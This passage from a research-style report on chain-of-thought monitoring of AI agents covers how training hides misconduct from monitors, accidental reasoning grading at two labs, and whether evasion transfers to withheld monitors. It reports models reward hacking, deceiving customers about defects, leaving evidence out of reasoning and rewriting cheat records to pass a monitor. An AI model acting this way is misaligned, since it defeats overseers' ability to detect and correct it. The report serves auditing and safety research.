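| A penalty on every word, for length or for drifting from the starting model | Training settings that show whether the penalty covers the reasoning |
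| Choosing between versions or prompts by their flags | Flag counts for the versions the operator rejected |
| Removing flagged examples from training data | The filter's instructions and a sample of what it removed |
| Copying an earlier model | A list of the models whose text went into training, and how each of those learned |
| Text that describes the monitor | A search of the training data and the agent's instructions |
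| A grader that sees reasoning by mistake | The exact text each grader received |

### Grading only the answer

OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong pressure to the chain of thought (CoT), and thezvi's rule is to train only on the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that a developer can follow both recommendations and still end up with misleading reasoning.

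One cause is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its answers may start to avoid it in its reasoning too. The other is that the model writes its reasoning first, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. When that answer earns a reward, training also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

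In an early version of the experiments, a small open model had to submit puzzle answers to a checking program. The researchers had made the puzzles impossible to solve honestly, so the model could pass only by reading the expected answer out of the program or by altering the program. They penalised the model when its explanations of its commands mentioned reading the program. The model kept cheating but mentioned reading the program less often, both in its explanations and in its reasoning, which the researchers had not graded.

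The paper proposes a remedy for each cause. A developer can use one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so that habits learned by the answer model don't spread to the reasoning model. It can also apply the penalty only to the answer. In the earlier notation, R = r − λm, training would then adjust the answer according to R but the reasoning according to the task reward *r* alone. These changes gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Penalizing only the answer is probably easier to ask of an operator, because it doesn't require training an extra model.

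A commercial model shows signs of the same problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that the model occasionally writes something like its private reasoning in messages to users. Training that makes those messages more pleasant may therefore also make the reasoning more pleasant and less likely to reveal secrets. Redwood Research, which criticised Anthropic's accidental grading most sharply, guesses that this overlap matters more than the accidental grading and is one of the main reasons Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do.

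### A penalty on every word

The studies by FAR found that strong regularisation, the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, helped keep an honest model honest, but it can have the opposite effect on written reasoning. The penalty works like a small reward for every word the starting model would have been likely to write. If that model rarely wrote about cheating, reasoning that mentions cheating is penalised more than reasoning that doesn't. An agent that can find a loophole without writing about it may then change its behaviour but keep reasoning in its old, innocent way.

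In repeated runs of preliminary experiments in 2026, open-weight coding models learned to cheat with or without the penalty, but those trained with it were less likely to mention the cheating. Applying the penalty only to the finished code roughly halved the problem. Leading developers rarely publish whether they use such a penalty, so outsiders can't tell how common the effect is.

Under Kaufmann and colleagues' scheme, this is a conflict between two rewards, even though nobody intended to reward the reasoning. An operator that says it puts no reward on reasoning text may be thinking only of rewards it designed to do so. The auditor should ask for every term in the training formula that depends on the reasoning, including terms that engineers regard as routine technical details.

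### Choosing versions and prompts by their flags

An operator that compares several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest flags may be choosing a version that misbehaves less, one whose misbehavior the monitor misses more often, or one that was lucky. The leaderboard case showed how large the effect of luck can be. Even with enough runs to remove that effect, the operator has to know whether its versions differ more in how often they misbehave or in how easily the monitor catches them.

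A rough calculation shows why. The number of violations caught is the number of violations multiplied by the monitor's recall. Suppose that the two vary independently between versions, with typical percentage spreads of *s*ᵥ for violations and *s*ᵣ for recall. If the spreads are small and false alarms don't matter much, the share of the expected fall in flags that comes from lower recall is:

share due to lower recall ≈ *s*ᵣ² / (*s*ᵥ² + *s*ᵣ²)

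If violations typically vary by 5% between versions and the monitor's recall by 10%, about 80% of the improvement comes from choosing an agent that the monitor catches less often. If the two spreads are swapped, that share falls to about 20%. An operator can estimate both spreads by carefully checking a sample of runs from several versions, including versions it rejected.

Rewriting prompts while watching the monitor's output is a similar search. In a stress test, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite records of known cheats so that its training monitor would be less likely to detect them. After a single rewrite, the monitor still caught every cheat often enough to raise a severe alert. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between them, about 40% of the cheats fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because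 it does not train against the monitor. The test also changed only the records, not an agent's behaviour. But an operator that adjusts an agent's instructions fifty times while reading the monitor's comments should expect some of its progress to come from making cheating harder to detect.

Anthropic acts on what its monitors find, and it describes several precautions. It looks for the cause of a problem before changing the training. It then builds a simple, fixed test that reproduces the problem and tries out remedies on it, but takes the training data from somewhere else. It keeps its main monitors and audits out of this process, as a teacher keeps the final exam separate from the practice papers.

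The company used this approach when early versions of Mythos Preview took more access than they needed or damaged things while working around obstacles. It added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for finishing the job. In the earlier calculation, hidden cheating scored higher than honesty only because it earned more task reward, so without that reward even a small penalty makes honesty score higher. Outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer followed such a procedure, but they can ask when it changed the training and what findings prompted each change.

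### Filtered examples and inherited habits

A promise to keep a monitor's score out of the reward doesn't cover fine-tuning a model on examples to imitate, because that kind of training involves no reward. The monitor can still influence the agent if the operator uses it to choose the examples.

Suppose the coding firm from the earlier example fine-tunes a new agent on a month of the old agent's runs, after removing every run that the monitor flagged. The filter removes 450 of the 500 violations and 1,990 clean runs. The remaining 97,560 runs contain 50 violations, a rate of about 0.05%, down from 0.5%. The new agent will probably behave better than the old one. But every violation left in its training data is one that the monitor missed, so the monitor's recall on the new agent is likely to be lower.

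Anthropic lists the filtering of fine-tuning data as an exception to its rule against training on CoT monitoring. Some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning examples came from earlier models, and Anthropic had run them through filters that could read the reasoning. Anthropic also filters fine-tuning data with the tools that monitor its reinforcement learning, although it says it doesn't directly train against those monitors. It can do the first without doing the second, so an auditor who asked only about rewards would not learn about the filter.

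Mythos Preview first learned to reason partly by imitating records from older Claude models, which had learned in the same way from still older ones. Anthropic traces this line back to models that did have some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The habit of leaving out such content could have passed down through several generations, even if nobody rewarded it again.

Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. Redwood thinks this inheritance and spillover from graded answers could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading OpenAI found, and it warns companies and campaigners against focusing too much on accidental grading. Nobody has measured how much monitorability a model loses by inheritance.

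### Text that describes the monitor

An agent can learn to hide from a monitor without receiving any verdicts from it. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on invented documents that taught them to conceal known product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more documents about concealing defects, and another copy on the same number of documents about a monitor that checked the chain of thought for signs of concealment and would have the model shut down if it found any. None of the documents contained examples of reasoning.

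The table below shows the outcomes across all test conversations for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The last two rows can be derived from the first two.

| | Model that read only about concealment | Model that also read about the monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceived the customer, detected | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceived the customer, undetected | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| Deceived the customer, total | 46.4% | 37.7% |
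| Monitor's recall | 96% | 32% |

The model that knew about the monitor deceived customers somewhat less often, but its undetected deception rose fifteenfold. Undetected deception also rose in the other seven models the researchers tested. The customer-support agent that Anwar and colleagues retrained for monitorability was made with the same recipe, and its monitor had similarly low recall before the retraining.

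When the researchers turned the model's reasoning off, it deceived customers only 16.6% of the time, so the written reasoning was helping it to deceive. But that reasoning often left out the details of the defect and discussed in general terms what to tell the customer. A separate model judged whether each piece of reasoning could have come from a conversation about a product with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the first model's reasoning but only 38.4% of the second's.

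The effect was weaker in a harder task, in which the model had to write a complete command to steal login credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on turns where the model wrote the command, and by 22.5% on turns where it had no need to mention the theft. This gives some support to Korbak and colleagues' argument that reasoning stays informative when the model needs it to do the task. Across the eight models, those better at reshaping their reasoning on request were also better at hiding (a correlation of 0.80). If that holds for larger models, the greater control over reasoning that OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra is a reason for concern.

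Haskins and colleagues also combined the documents with reinforcement learning on coding problems that had a loophole. A monitor penalised the model for reasoning about exploiting it. Models that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than models that had not. Knowing about a monitor may therefore make direct training against it more dangerous.

One reader of the work suggested a more innocent explanation. The documents included a company rule against confirming internal information to outsiders, and the model may have applied that rule to its reasoning once it learned that someone else was reading it. The researchers aren't sure how much of the effect comes from understanding the monitor and how much from a learned habit of avoiding certain subjects. They also trained the models on data with far more of this kind of text than ordinary training data would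 contain, and used a simpler monitor than a leading company would. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it has happened in a commercial model.

An operator can take simple precautions to keep details of its monitor out of training data. Anthropic keeps public safety tests out of its training data by looking for canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that mark a document for exclusion. An operator could put the same kind of marker in its monitor's prompts, manuals and incident reports. Published text tends to end up in training data, so rules that require operators to publish details of their monitors should allow for this risk.

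### How two laboratories graded reasoning by accident

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. It had exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, to grading. According to Redwood Research, this seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether avoiding such exposure was a priority. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped clear up the confusion.

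A technical error in the training of Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed and reported this error, then disclosed a much larger one in April 2026. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (practice attempts at a task), the code that calculated the reward had access to the reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

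Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's processes and, in the same article, praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, citing reports that staff were working hard on the problem and how openly the models described their intention to misbehave. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built an automated detector for CoT grading, run it on past training, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of training runs. Redwood's researchers were well informed and were looking for exactly this problem, but couldn't detect it from outside.

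The two companies followed up in different ways. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's capabilities. It replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well, which suggests that the original wording contained no private code. It also gave the model secret side tasks while a monitor watched. Among runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected 3.8% of the time in one set of tests, compared with about 0% for earlier models, while another set showed no clear change.

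These tests help judge how far to trust the model's reasoning, but they can't show what the error did, because the rise to 3.8% might come from the exposed reasoning or from Mythos Preview being more capable. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected the model. The consequences for its safety case are limited because, as Redwood Research notes, Anthropic's risk reports don't depend heavily on readable reasoning.

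OpenAI tried to measure the effect of the grading itself, which makes its case the more useful one to follow step by step.

### What OpenAI's tests can rule out

OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores. According to Redwood Research, graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when their prompts were worded slightly differently. So any effect of seeing the reasoning was no larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. But if rewording changes 3% of verdicts, this comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. Redwood would have liked to see the average change in score divided by the ordinary spread of scores during training.

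OpenAI then checked the models themselves, using the score from *Monitoring Monitorability*. The score stayed fairly steady through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found the score unaffected, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Together, these tests make it unlikely that the accident had a large and general effect on the models' reasoning. Redwood says the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. They provide much less evidence about narrow effects, such as the earlier case where a model stops admitting to misaligned goals but keeps its monitorability score. In Redwood's example, the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader penalizes it only in those runs.

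Such a model might still reveal a harmful act in its reasoning when carrying it out, so the monitor would keep much of its value. But the developer would lose an early warning that the model had the goal. Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed this kind of evidence.

### Why an outsider cannot finish the calculation

The pressure in Redwood's example depends on the total amount of training (*T*), the share of runs in which the grader saw the reasoning (*s*) and the share of those in which this changed the score (*a*):

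affected training = *T* × *s* × *a*

With *s* at 1.5% and *a* at 0.1%, the affected share is 0.0015% of the training, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Redwood Research gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large, and reuses that figure when it argues that the affected part of OpenAI's training could still be larger than all the training in almost any published experiment on how fast monitorability declines.

The error affects that comparison. OpenAI doesn't disclose *T* because it considers the figure commercially sensitive, but Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The incorrect share would then be 1.5 billion tokens and the correct one 150 million. If we assume for illustration that each practice run takes 1,000 tokens, 150 million tokens is 150,000 practice runs, fewer than the 384,000 attempts in the earlier combined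 academic example. The incorrect figure would give 1.5 million, about four times as many as in that example. Redwood's concern is still reasonable, but the correct figure puts the affected training within the range of small experiments.

An outsider can't settle the matter by correcting the arithmetic, because *T* could be several times larger or smaller than Redwood's guess. The value of *a* is also uncertain, because OpenAI's comparison of graders gives only an upper limit. Redwood assumes that weak pressure over many runs has the same effect as strong pressure over proportionately fewer runs, and knows of no strong evidence against this. Even with all three numbers, an outsider would still need to know how much pressure it takes to change the habit in question.

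OpenAI partly worked around the secrecy by running experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. It reported that all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidental grading did in any released model, which lets readers compare the two amounts without learning either. Certain features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change substantially in the experiments. Redwood found this convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but it points out that a rare admission of bad intentions might disappear much faster than a confident tone. It would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with habits of that kind.

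Redwood finds OpenAI's analysis very reasonable if the missing information would support its conclusion, somewhat weaker if readers ignore every claim made without evidence, and "absolutely not convincing" if they suspect OpenAI of reporting selectively. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, which counts in its favour. But regulators and insurers need procedures that also work for operators who would report selectively. They could ask to see *T* in confidence, or have an auditor who has seen it confirm that the affected training falls below an agreed limit.

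### Checking the graders directly

Preventing this kind of exposure is much easier than working out its effects afterwards. Redwood Research suggests that someone at Anthropic could have caught the 8% error by reading the exact input to the reward calculation in 100 randomly chosen episodes, if they knew to look for reasoning text. If a share *p* of episodes is exposed, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes includes no exposed ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

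| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 checks find nothing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

A hundred checks would almost certainly have revealed Anthropic's larger error, probably have revealed an exposure the size of OpenAI's, and almost certainly have missed the small error in Opus 4.6. Because the larger error lay in particular training environments (the tasks together with the code that runs and grades them), an auditor would do better to check every environment at least once than to pick episodes at random. Redwood also recommends checking the end of training more closely, because a few samples there may have more influence on the finished model.

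A different check, which software can run on a large scale, is to change only the reasoning in a training run and have the grader score the run again. If the score changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice, the reasoning is probably influencing the reward. This check can catch a leak that nobody noticed in the code, but it could miss a grader that receives the reasoning but is rarely affected by it. Reading the grader's input would show that it receives the reasoning, so an auditor should ask for both checks.

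Redwood estimates that one person at Anthropic would have needed a few hours to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and about two weeks to set up a process that would catch most faulty environments before training. It suspects that many teams were building environments independently, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all their work. The five teams at the coding firm were organized in much the same way. Redwood expects such errors to become more common as developers hand more of this work to AI agents.

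Anthropic's statement of its practice for Opus 4.5 didn't prevent the errors in later models. An auditor therefore needs more than a policy statement. They also need the graders' inputs, the data filters, the list of earlier models, and the results of every scan, with its date and the parts of training it didn't cover.

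## Whether evasion carries over to a monitor the operator never had

An outside principal withholds a monitor from the operator to catch misconduct that the operator's own monitor has stopped catching. But if training has taught the agent to leave its misconduct out of its reasoning, the withheld monitor may find as little as the operator's when it reads the same reasoning. The value of withholding a monitor therefore depends on transfer, the extent to which evasion learned against one monitor also lowers the recall of another.

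### A ratio for transfer

A monitor's miss rate is the share of real misconduct that it fails to flag, or 100% minus its recall. The transfer ratio compares how much the two monitors' miss rates rise when the operator trains against only one of them:

transfer ratio = rise in the withheld monitor's miss rate / rise in the accessible monitor's miss rate

At the coding firm in the earlier example, training raised the accessible monitor's miss rate from 10% to 70%. Suppose the firm's insurer has a monitor that the firm has never used, and that monitor's miss rate rises from 15% to 25% over the same period. The transfer ratio is (25 − 15) / (70 − 10), or one sixth.

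The table shows what other ratios would mean for the 400 violations the agent commits in a month after training. The last column is the total the insurer would estimate, leaving out false alarms, if it still assumed that its monitor catches 85% of violations.

| Transfer ratio | Withheld monitor's miss rate | Violations missed | Violations flagged | Insurer's estimate of the total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
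| 0 | 15% | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| 1/6 | 25% | 100 | 300 | 353 |
| 1/2 | 45% | 180 | 220 | 259 |
| 1 | 75% | 300 | 100 | 118 |

With a ratio of one sixth, the withheld monitor is still very useful. It misses only 100 violations in all, so it must catch at least 180 of the 280 that the accessible monitor misses. With a ratio of 1, the withheld monitor does worse than the accessible one because it was weaker to begin with. The insurer would also conclude that violations had fallen from 500 to 118 when they had fallen only to 400.

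The ratio can go above 1 or below 0, and it means little if the accessible monitor's miss rate has barely changed. Both monitors have to judge the same runs, and their false-alarm rates have to stay about the same, because a monitor can miss less by flagging more. A rise in both miss rates doesn't prove that the agent has learned to hide. When the firm's teams repaired the faults that were easy to see, recall fell from 90% to 64% without any hiding. A withheld monitor that found the same faults easy to see would have lost recall too.

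### Missing evidence and fooled monitors

An agent can escape a flag because its monitor has a particular weakness or because the evidence is no longer there. The string-matching monitor that Skaf and colleagues used had a weakness that a language model might not share, so the evasion could have carried over poorly to a language model monitor. But if an agent writes nothing about its misconduct, a different monitor reading the same text may not catch it either.

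Anwar and colleagues proved that a monitor can gain at most √(2*I*) in accuracy from reading the reasoning, where *I* is the information that the reasoning carries about the misconduct. This limit applies to every monitor that reads the reasoning, including one the operator has never seen. If training reduces *I* from 0.08 to 0.005, the limit falls from 40 percentage points to 10.

A rough formula shows how the two kinds of evasion combine. Let *q* be the share of the accessible monitor's new misses that come from missing evidence. Let *s* be the share of its other new misses that also fool the withheld monitor. If the withheld monitor would have caught all these cases before training, then:

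transfer ratio ≈ *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*

If no evidence is missing and *s* is one sixth, the ratio is one sixth. If half of the new misses come from missing evidence, the ratio rises to about 0.58. Even a withheld monitor that shared none of the accessible monitor's weaknesses would then have a ratio of 0.5. Choosing a different base model for the withheld monitor can lower *s* but not *q*.

A shared base model and similar instructions should raise *s*. Shared training data can also give different models the same gaps. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that monitors trained on cheating that researchers requested may miss cheating that emerges during reinforcement learning. If two suppliers both trained their monitors on requested examples, both monitors could miss cheating that emerges this way.

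The withheld monitor can lower *q* only if it uses evidence that the agent hasn't learned to remove. A monitor that reads the agent's actions might have caught the edited tests that OpenAI's reasoning-only monitor missed. But the research on output supervision, described earlier, found that pressure on an agent's answers can also change its reasoning, so training against a monitor of either one may reduce the recall of a monitor of the other. Records that the agent doesn't write, such as a server's own log of which files changed, should be safer.

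Evasion may also transfer less on tasks that force an agent to write out its plan, unless the agent writes it in a form only it understands. In the equation-solving experiments by Anwar and colleagues, such coded reasoning was less common than leaving out steps.

Anwar and colleagues cite a finding by Stickland and Korbak (2025) that a model trained to write coded reasoning is best monitored by itself, because another model can't interpret the code. A withheld monitor built on the agent's own model might therefore catch things that an unrelated model would miss, but it may also judge the agent too leniently. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Current models seem much more likely to leave things out of their reasoning than to write it in code, so the risk of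 leniency probably matters more for now than the ability to read code.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Research on shared errors gives some idea of how large *s* might be. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap more, after allowing for chance, as the models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

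Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors between models from the same company or with the same architecture. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. An outside principal would naturally look for a capable model from a different company, but that model might make many of the same mistakes.

Most of these results concern models answering questions, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) provides a small example of models judging agents' conduct. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which come from rival companies, to decide whether agents had taken forbidden shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. In a deliberately difficult sample checked by a human, 25 cases had clear labels, and each model matched the human on 19 of them. The models agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, and both were wrong in five of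 those.

By these counts, each model made six mistakes, five of which they shared. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have shared only one or two. The sample is tiny, and hard cases tend to mislead everyone, so the overlap on ordinary runs could be smaller. Still, agreement between judges from two companies is clearly weaker confirmation than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

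Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second monitor even before any training takes place. If *a* and *w* are the miss rates of the accessible and withheld monitors, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = *aw* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*w*(1 − *w*))

If two monitors miss 10% and 15% of violations and their misses are uncorrelated, they would both miss the same 1.5% of violations, or about 8 of the coding firm's original 500. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, the overlap would be 6.9%, or about 34.

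However, a correlation measured before training doesn't reveal the transfer ratio, because training favours the accessible monitor's errors that the agent can find and exploit, and these may not be typical. They could be oddities that no other model shares, or broad blind spots that most models have, such as trusting confident explanations.

### The older version of the question

Developers met a similar problem when they began to train language models on scores from a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The score only approximates what people want, so a language model can learn to earn high scores with poor answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained smaller ones on answer comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised a language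 model against one of the smaller models and scored the results with the large model, which played no part in that optimisation.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the withheld score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the withheld score as a function of *d*, the square root of a standard measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point:

choosing the best of several answers: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

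reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here α is the early benefit from optimisation and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the withheld score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. Someone who saw only the proxy's score would have no reason to stop at the peak.

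This is encouraging for withheld monitors, because the withheld model detected that the answers were getting worse. But the experiment defined that model's judgments as correct, so it couldn't show a withheld monitor wrongly approving the same answers as the proxy. That is the main danger for an outside principal whose monitor is imperfect.

Two later studies used separate AI judges to check the judge that supplied the reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), researchers trained models on mathematics problems and had GPT-4o score a sample of 1,000 at each checkpoint. With one small, specially trained judge, the training reward moved well away from GPT-4o's score after about 450 rounds, but the two scores stayed close with the other judges tested. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models as the separate check and reports a similar contrast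 for medical and scientific answers graded against checklists.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the panel before training | What happened during training |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76–82% | Its score rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | The two scores stayed close |

GPT-OSS-120B still made mistakes. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the credit that this monitor newly gave during training in medicine, and 19% to 28% in science, but neither share trended upward. A stronger accessible monitor may therefore leave less evasion to carry over.

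Both studies suggest that much of what fools a weak judge doesn't fool a stronger one. But they detect evasion by looking for disagreement between the two judges. If an answer fools both, both scores go up and the result looks like real improvement. Such comparisons are therefore biased towards finding low transfer, unless they also include a measure of the truth that is independent of both judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness* also found weaknesses common to specially trained judges and general-purpose models, so a low ratio for one pair of judges may not hold for another.

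In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) got better results by combining several reward models and trusting an answer less when the models disagreed about it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such groups reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share some errors. Groups whose members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage of training, did better than groups whose members differed only in the final stage. This is some of the best evidence that evasion carries over more between monitors that share a base model.

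*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose blind spots its members share. It recommends testing whether exploits carry over between members, as well as how often the members agree. An operator that trains an agent against five monitors and reports that none of them flags it has shown very little about whether a sixth would.

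### Hiding on tasks the agent has not seen

There is better evidence that hiding carries over to new tasks. Zhou and Tao cite a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who trained two small open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. Each question came with extra information that the models were told to ignore, such as a leaked score or the user's own opinion. Training rewarded the models for using this information anyway and penalised them for revealing that they had.

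The researchers had four sets of such questions. They trained the models on three sets, along with 800 ordinary exam questions, and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each set had been the test set. They also tested the models on medical questions in which a user held a dangerous false belief. They trained with four random seeds.

When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models cheated on almost every question of the kinds they had trained on, and the monitor flagged almost none of that reasoning. In the clearest runs, the models also cheated on the unseen set and the medical questions, and the monitor again caught almost none of it. The published graphs show the clearest of the four runs, so they show that this can happen but not how often. Removing the formatting that marked the extra information weakened the effect. The larger model kept hiding its cheating in two of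 the four rounds.

The tests used new tasks but the same monitor. If an operator had the old tasks and that monitor, an outsider who used the monitor to test the agent on new questions would still see few flags. The result matters for monitors withheld from the operator because it suggests that the agent learned something more general than how to pass on particular questions. A general habit of not mentioning forbidden information would probably defeat other readers of the reasoning too.

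A second condition comes closer to testing a new monitor. The researchers applied the penalty only to the summary that the model wrote after its reasoning. Detection from the reasoning still fell on both the unseen set and the medical questions, so evasion carried over from a monitor that read one text to a monitor that read another. But the same model wrote both texts, and the results don't show whether a monitor built on a different model would have caught more. The tasks were also simple enough that the models could cheat without writing anything about it, which probably made hiding easier.

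### The few direct tests

A direct test would train an agent against one monitor of its chain of thought (CoT), then measure how much recall both that monitor and a withheld one had lost. There appears to be no published experiment that reports all the figures needed for a transfer ratio. The evidence on CoT monitors currently looks like this:

| | Monitor used in training | A different monitor |
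|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | Recall collapsed in several experiments | No transfer ratio reported |
| New tasks | Recall stayed near zero in the clearest runs | Tested for openness, but not for evasion |

Zhou and Tao, summarizing earlier work, report that evasion has carried over to activation-reading monitors the model never trained against.

Some experiments came close to testing this transfer for CoT monitors. Anwar and colleagues trained their coding model against a monitor built on Alibaba's Qwen, then repeated the experiment with one built on Meta's Llama. Both times, the model eventually cheated while its reasoning looked acceptable, so the failure isn't peculiar to one monitor. But because they trained against each monitor separately, the experiment doesn't show whether evasion of one would have defeated the other. The Llama monitor did reject some plausible reasoning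 that the Qwen monitor accepted, which suggests that transfer between them might be incomplete. In their later work on restoring monitorability, they seem to have used the same monitor for training and testing, so the recall of 1.4% before the repair doesn't measure transfer either.

Haskins and colleagues trained models on documents about a monitor, and the models learned to leave things out before they had received any verdicts, so the habit need not be tied to one monitor. But the study had no accessible monitor for comparison, so it doesn't give a transfer ratio.

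In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the closest design, rewarding models for being open. They added something to a question, such as a hint or pressure to deceive, and tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the addition had influenced the answer. In their reinforcement learning experiment, a Qwen model judged the practice runs, and three other models then served as monitors on tasks not used in training. The table gives the change in a 0-to-100 score that combines recall with how rarely the monitor raised false alarms when the addition had not produced the intended answer.

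| Model trained | Qwen3-32B as monitor | Llama 3.3-70B as monitor | GPT-OSS-120B as monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +2.8 | +5.0 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | +20.4 | +9.2 | +30.5 |

All nine scores rose, so the benefit wasn't confined to the judge used in training. The monitor from the same family as that judge never had the largest gain. But Fu and colleagues don't report how much the training judge improved, so no ratio can be calculated, even for openness. They also didn't test the models when told to conceal something or evade a monitor.

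One of their examples suggests why openness and omission might both carry over. They asked a model how it would market a privacy app that secretly collected users' data, and told it that downloads would suffer if it didn't promote privacy. Before training, the model rejected the pressure to deceive in its reasoning but promoted privacy in its answer anyway. Three monitors each judged this reasoning four times; two never detected the influence, and the third detected it once. After training, the model acknowledged the pressure in its reasoning, and all three monitors detected the influence every time. This is a single chosen example, but three monitors from different developers almost always missed the influence when the model didn't acknowledge it.

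The scores also involve an uncertainty that would affect any transfer ratio based on such tests. A model might have given the same answer without the added pressure, so not every deceptive answer is the pressure's doing. Suppose that a model deceives in 80% of runs with the pressure and 20% without it. At least three quarters of the deceptive answers under pressure, (80 − 20) / 80, must then be due to the pressure. Call that share *R*. If a monitor detects the influence in 60% of the deceptive answers, its recall on those that the pressure really caused lies between two limits:

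(0.60 + *R* − 1) / *R* ≤ recall ≤ 0.60 / *R*

With *R* at 0.75, recall could be between about 47% and 80%. The scores in the table use the upper limit. All nine scores also rose when calculated from the lower limit, though two rose by less than one point. On one task, after a different kind of training, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points while the one based on the lower limit fell by 6. A researcher who calculated a transfer ratio from such data would need to give a range for each monitor.

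An operator also shouldn't copy this reward as it stands. A model earned 4 points for giving in to the pressure and saying so in its reasoning, but nothing for ignoring the pressure. That suits an experiment on whether models can learn to be open, but in a working agent it could encourage the agent to misbehave openly.

The insurer's ratio of one sixth is therefore an invented figure. If its monitor reads only the agent's reasoning, a ratio of one half or more would be a safer assumption, because the most common form of evasion in these experiments was leaving the evidence out. The insurer has more reason to hope for a low ratio if its monitor also reads records that the agent can't edit.

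## Deciding what to withhold from the operator

The coding firm's insurer could keep its monitor's weights secret and still tell the firm what the monitor looks for, which company built it and how many violations it found last month. Most of this information would help both an honest firm and one that wanted its agent to escape the monitor, so the insurer has to weigh each item separately and decide who at the firm may have it.

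### What each item is worth to the operator

The table assumes that an outside principal runs the monitor to measure an agent's conduct.

| Item | What the operator could do with it | Why it may honestly need it | What withholding it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Score any number of practice runs in private | To block bad actions at once, without sending client data outside | The operator can't protect itself with this monitor or study its errors |
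| Prompt | Shape the agent around what the monitor looks for | To check that the monitor understands what the agent has permission to do | Misunderstandings last longer |
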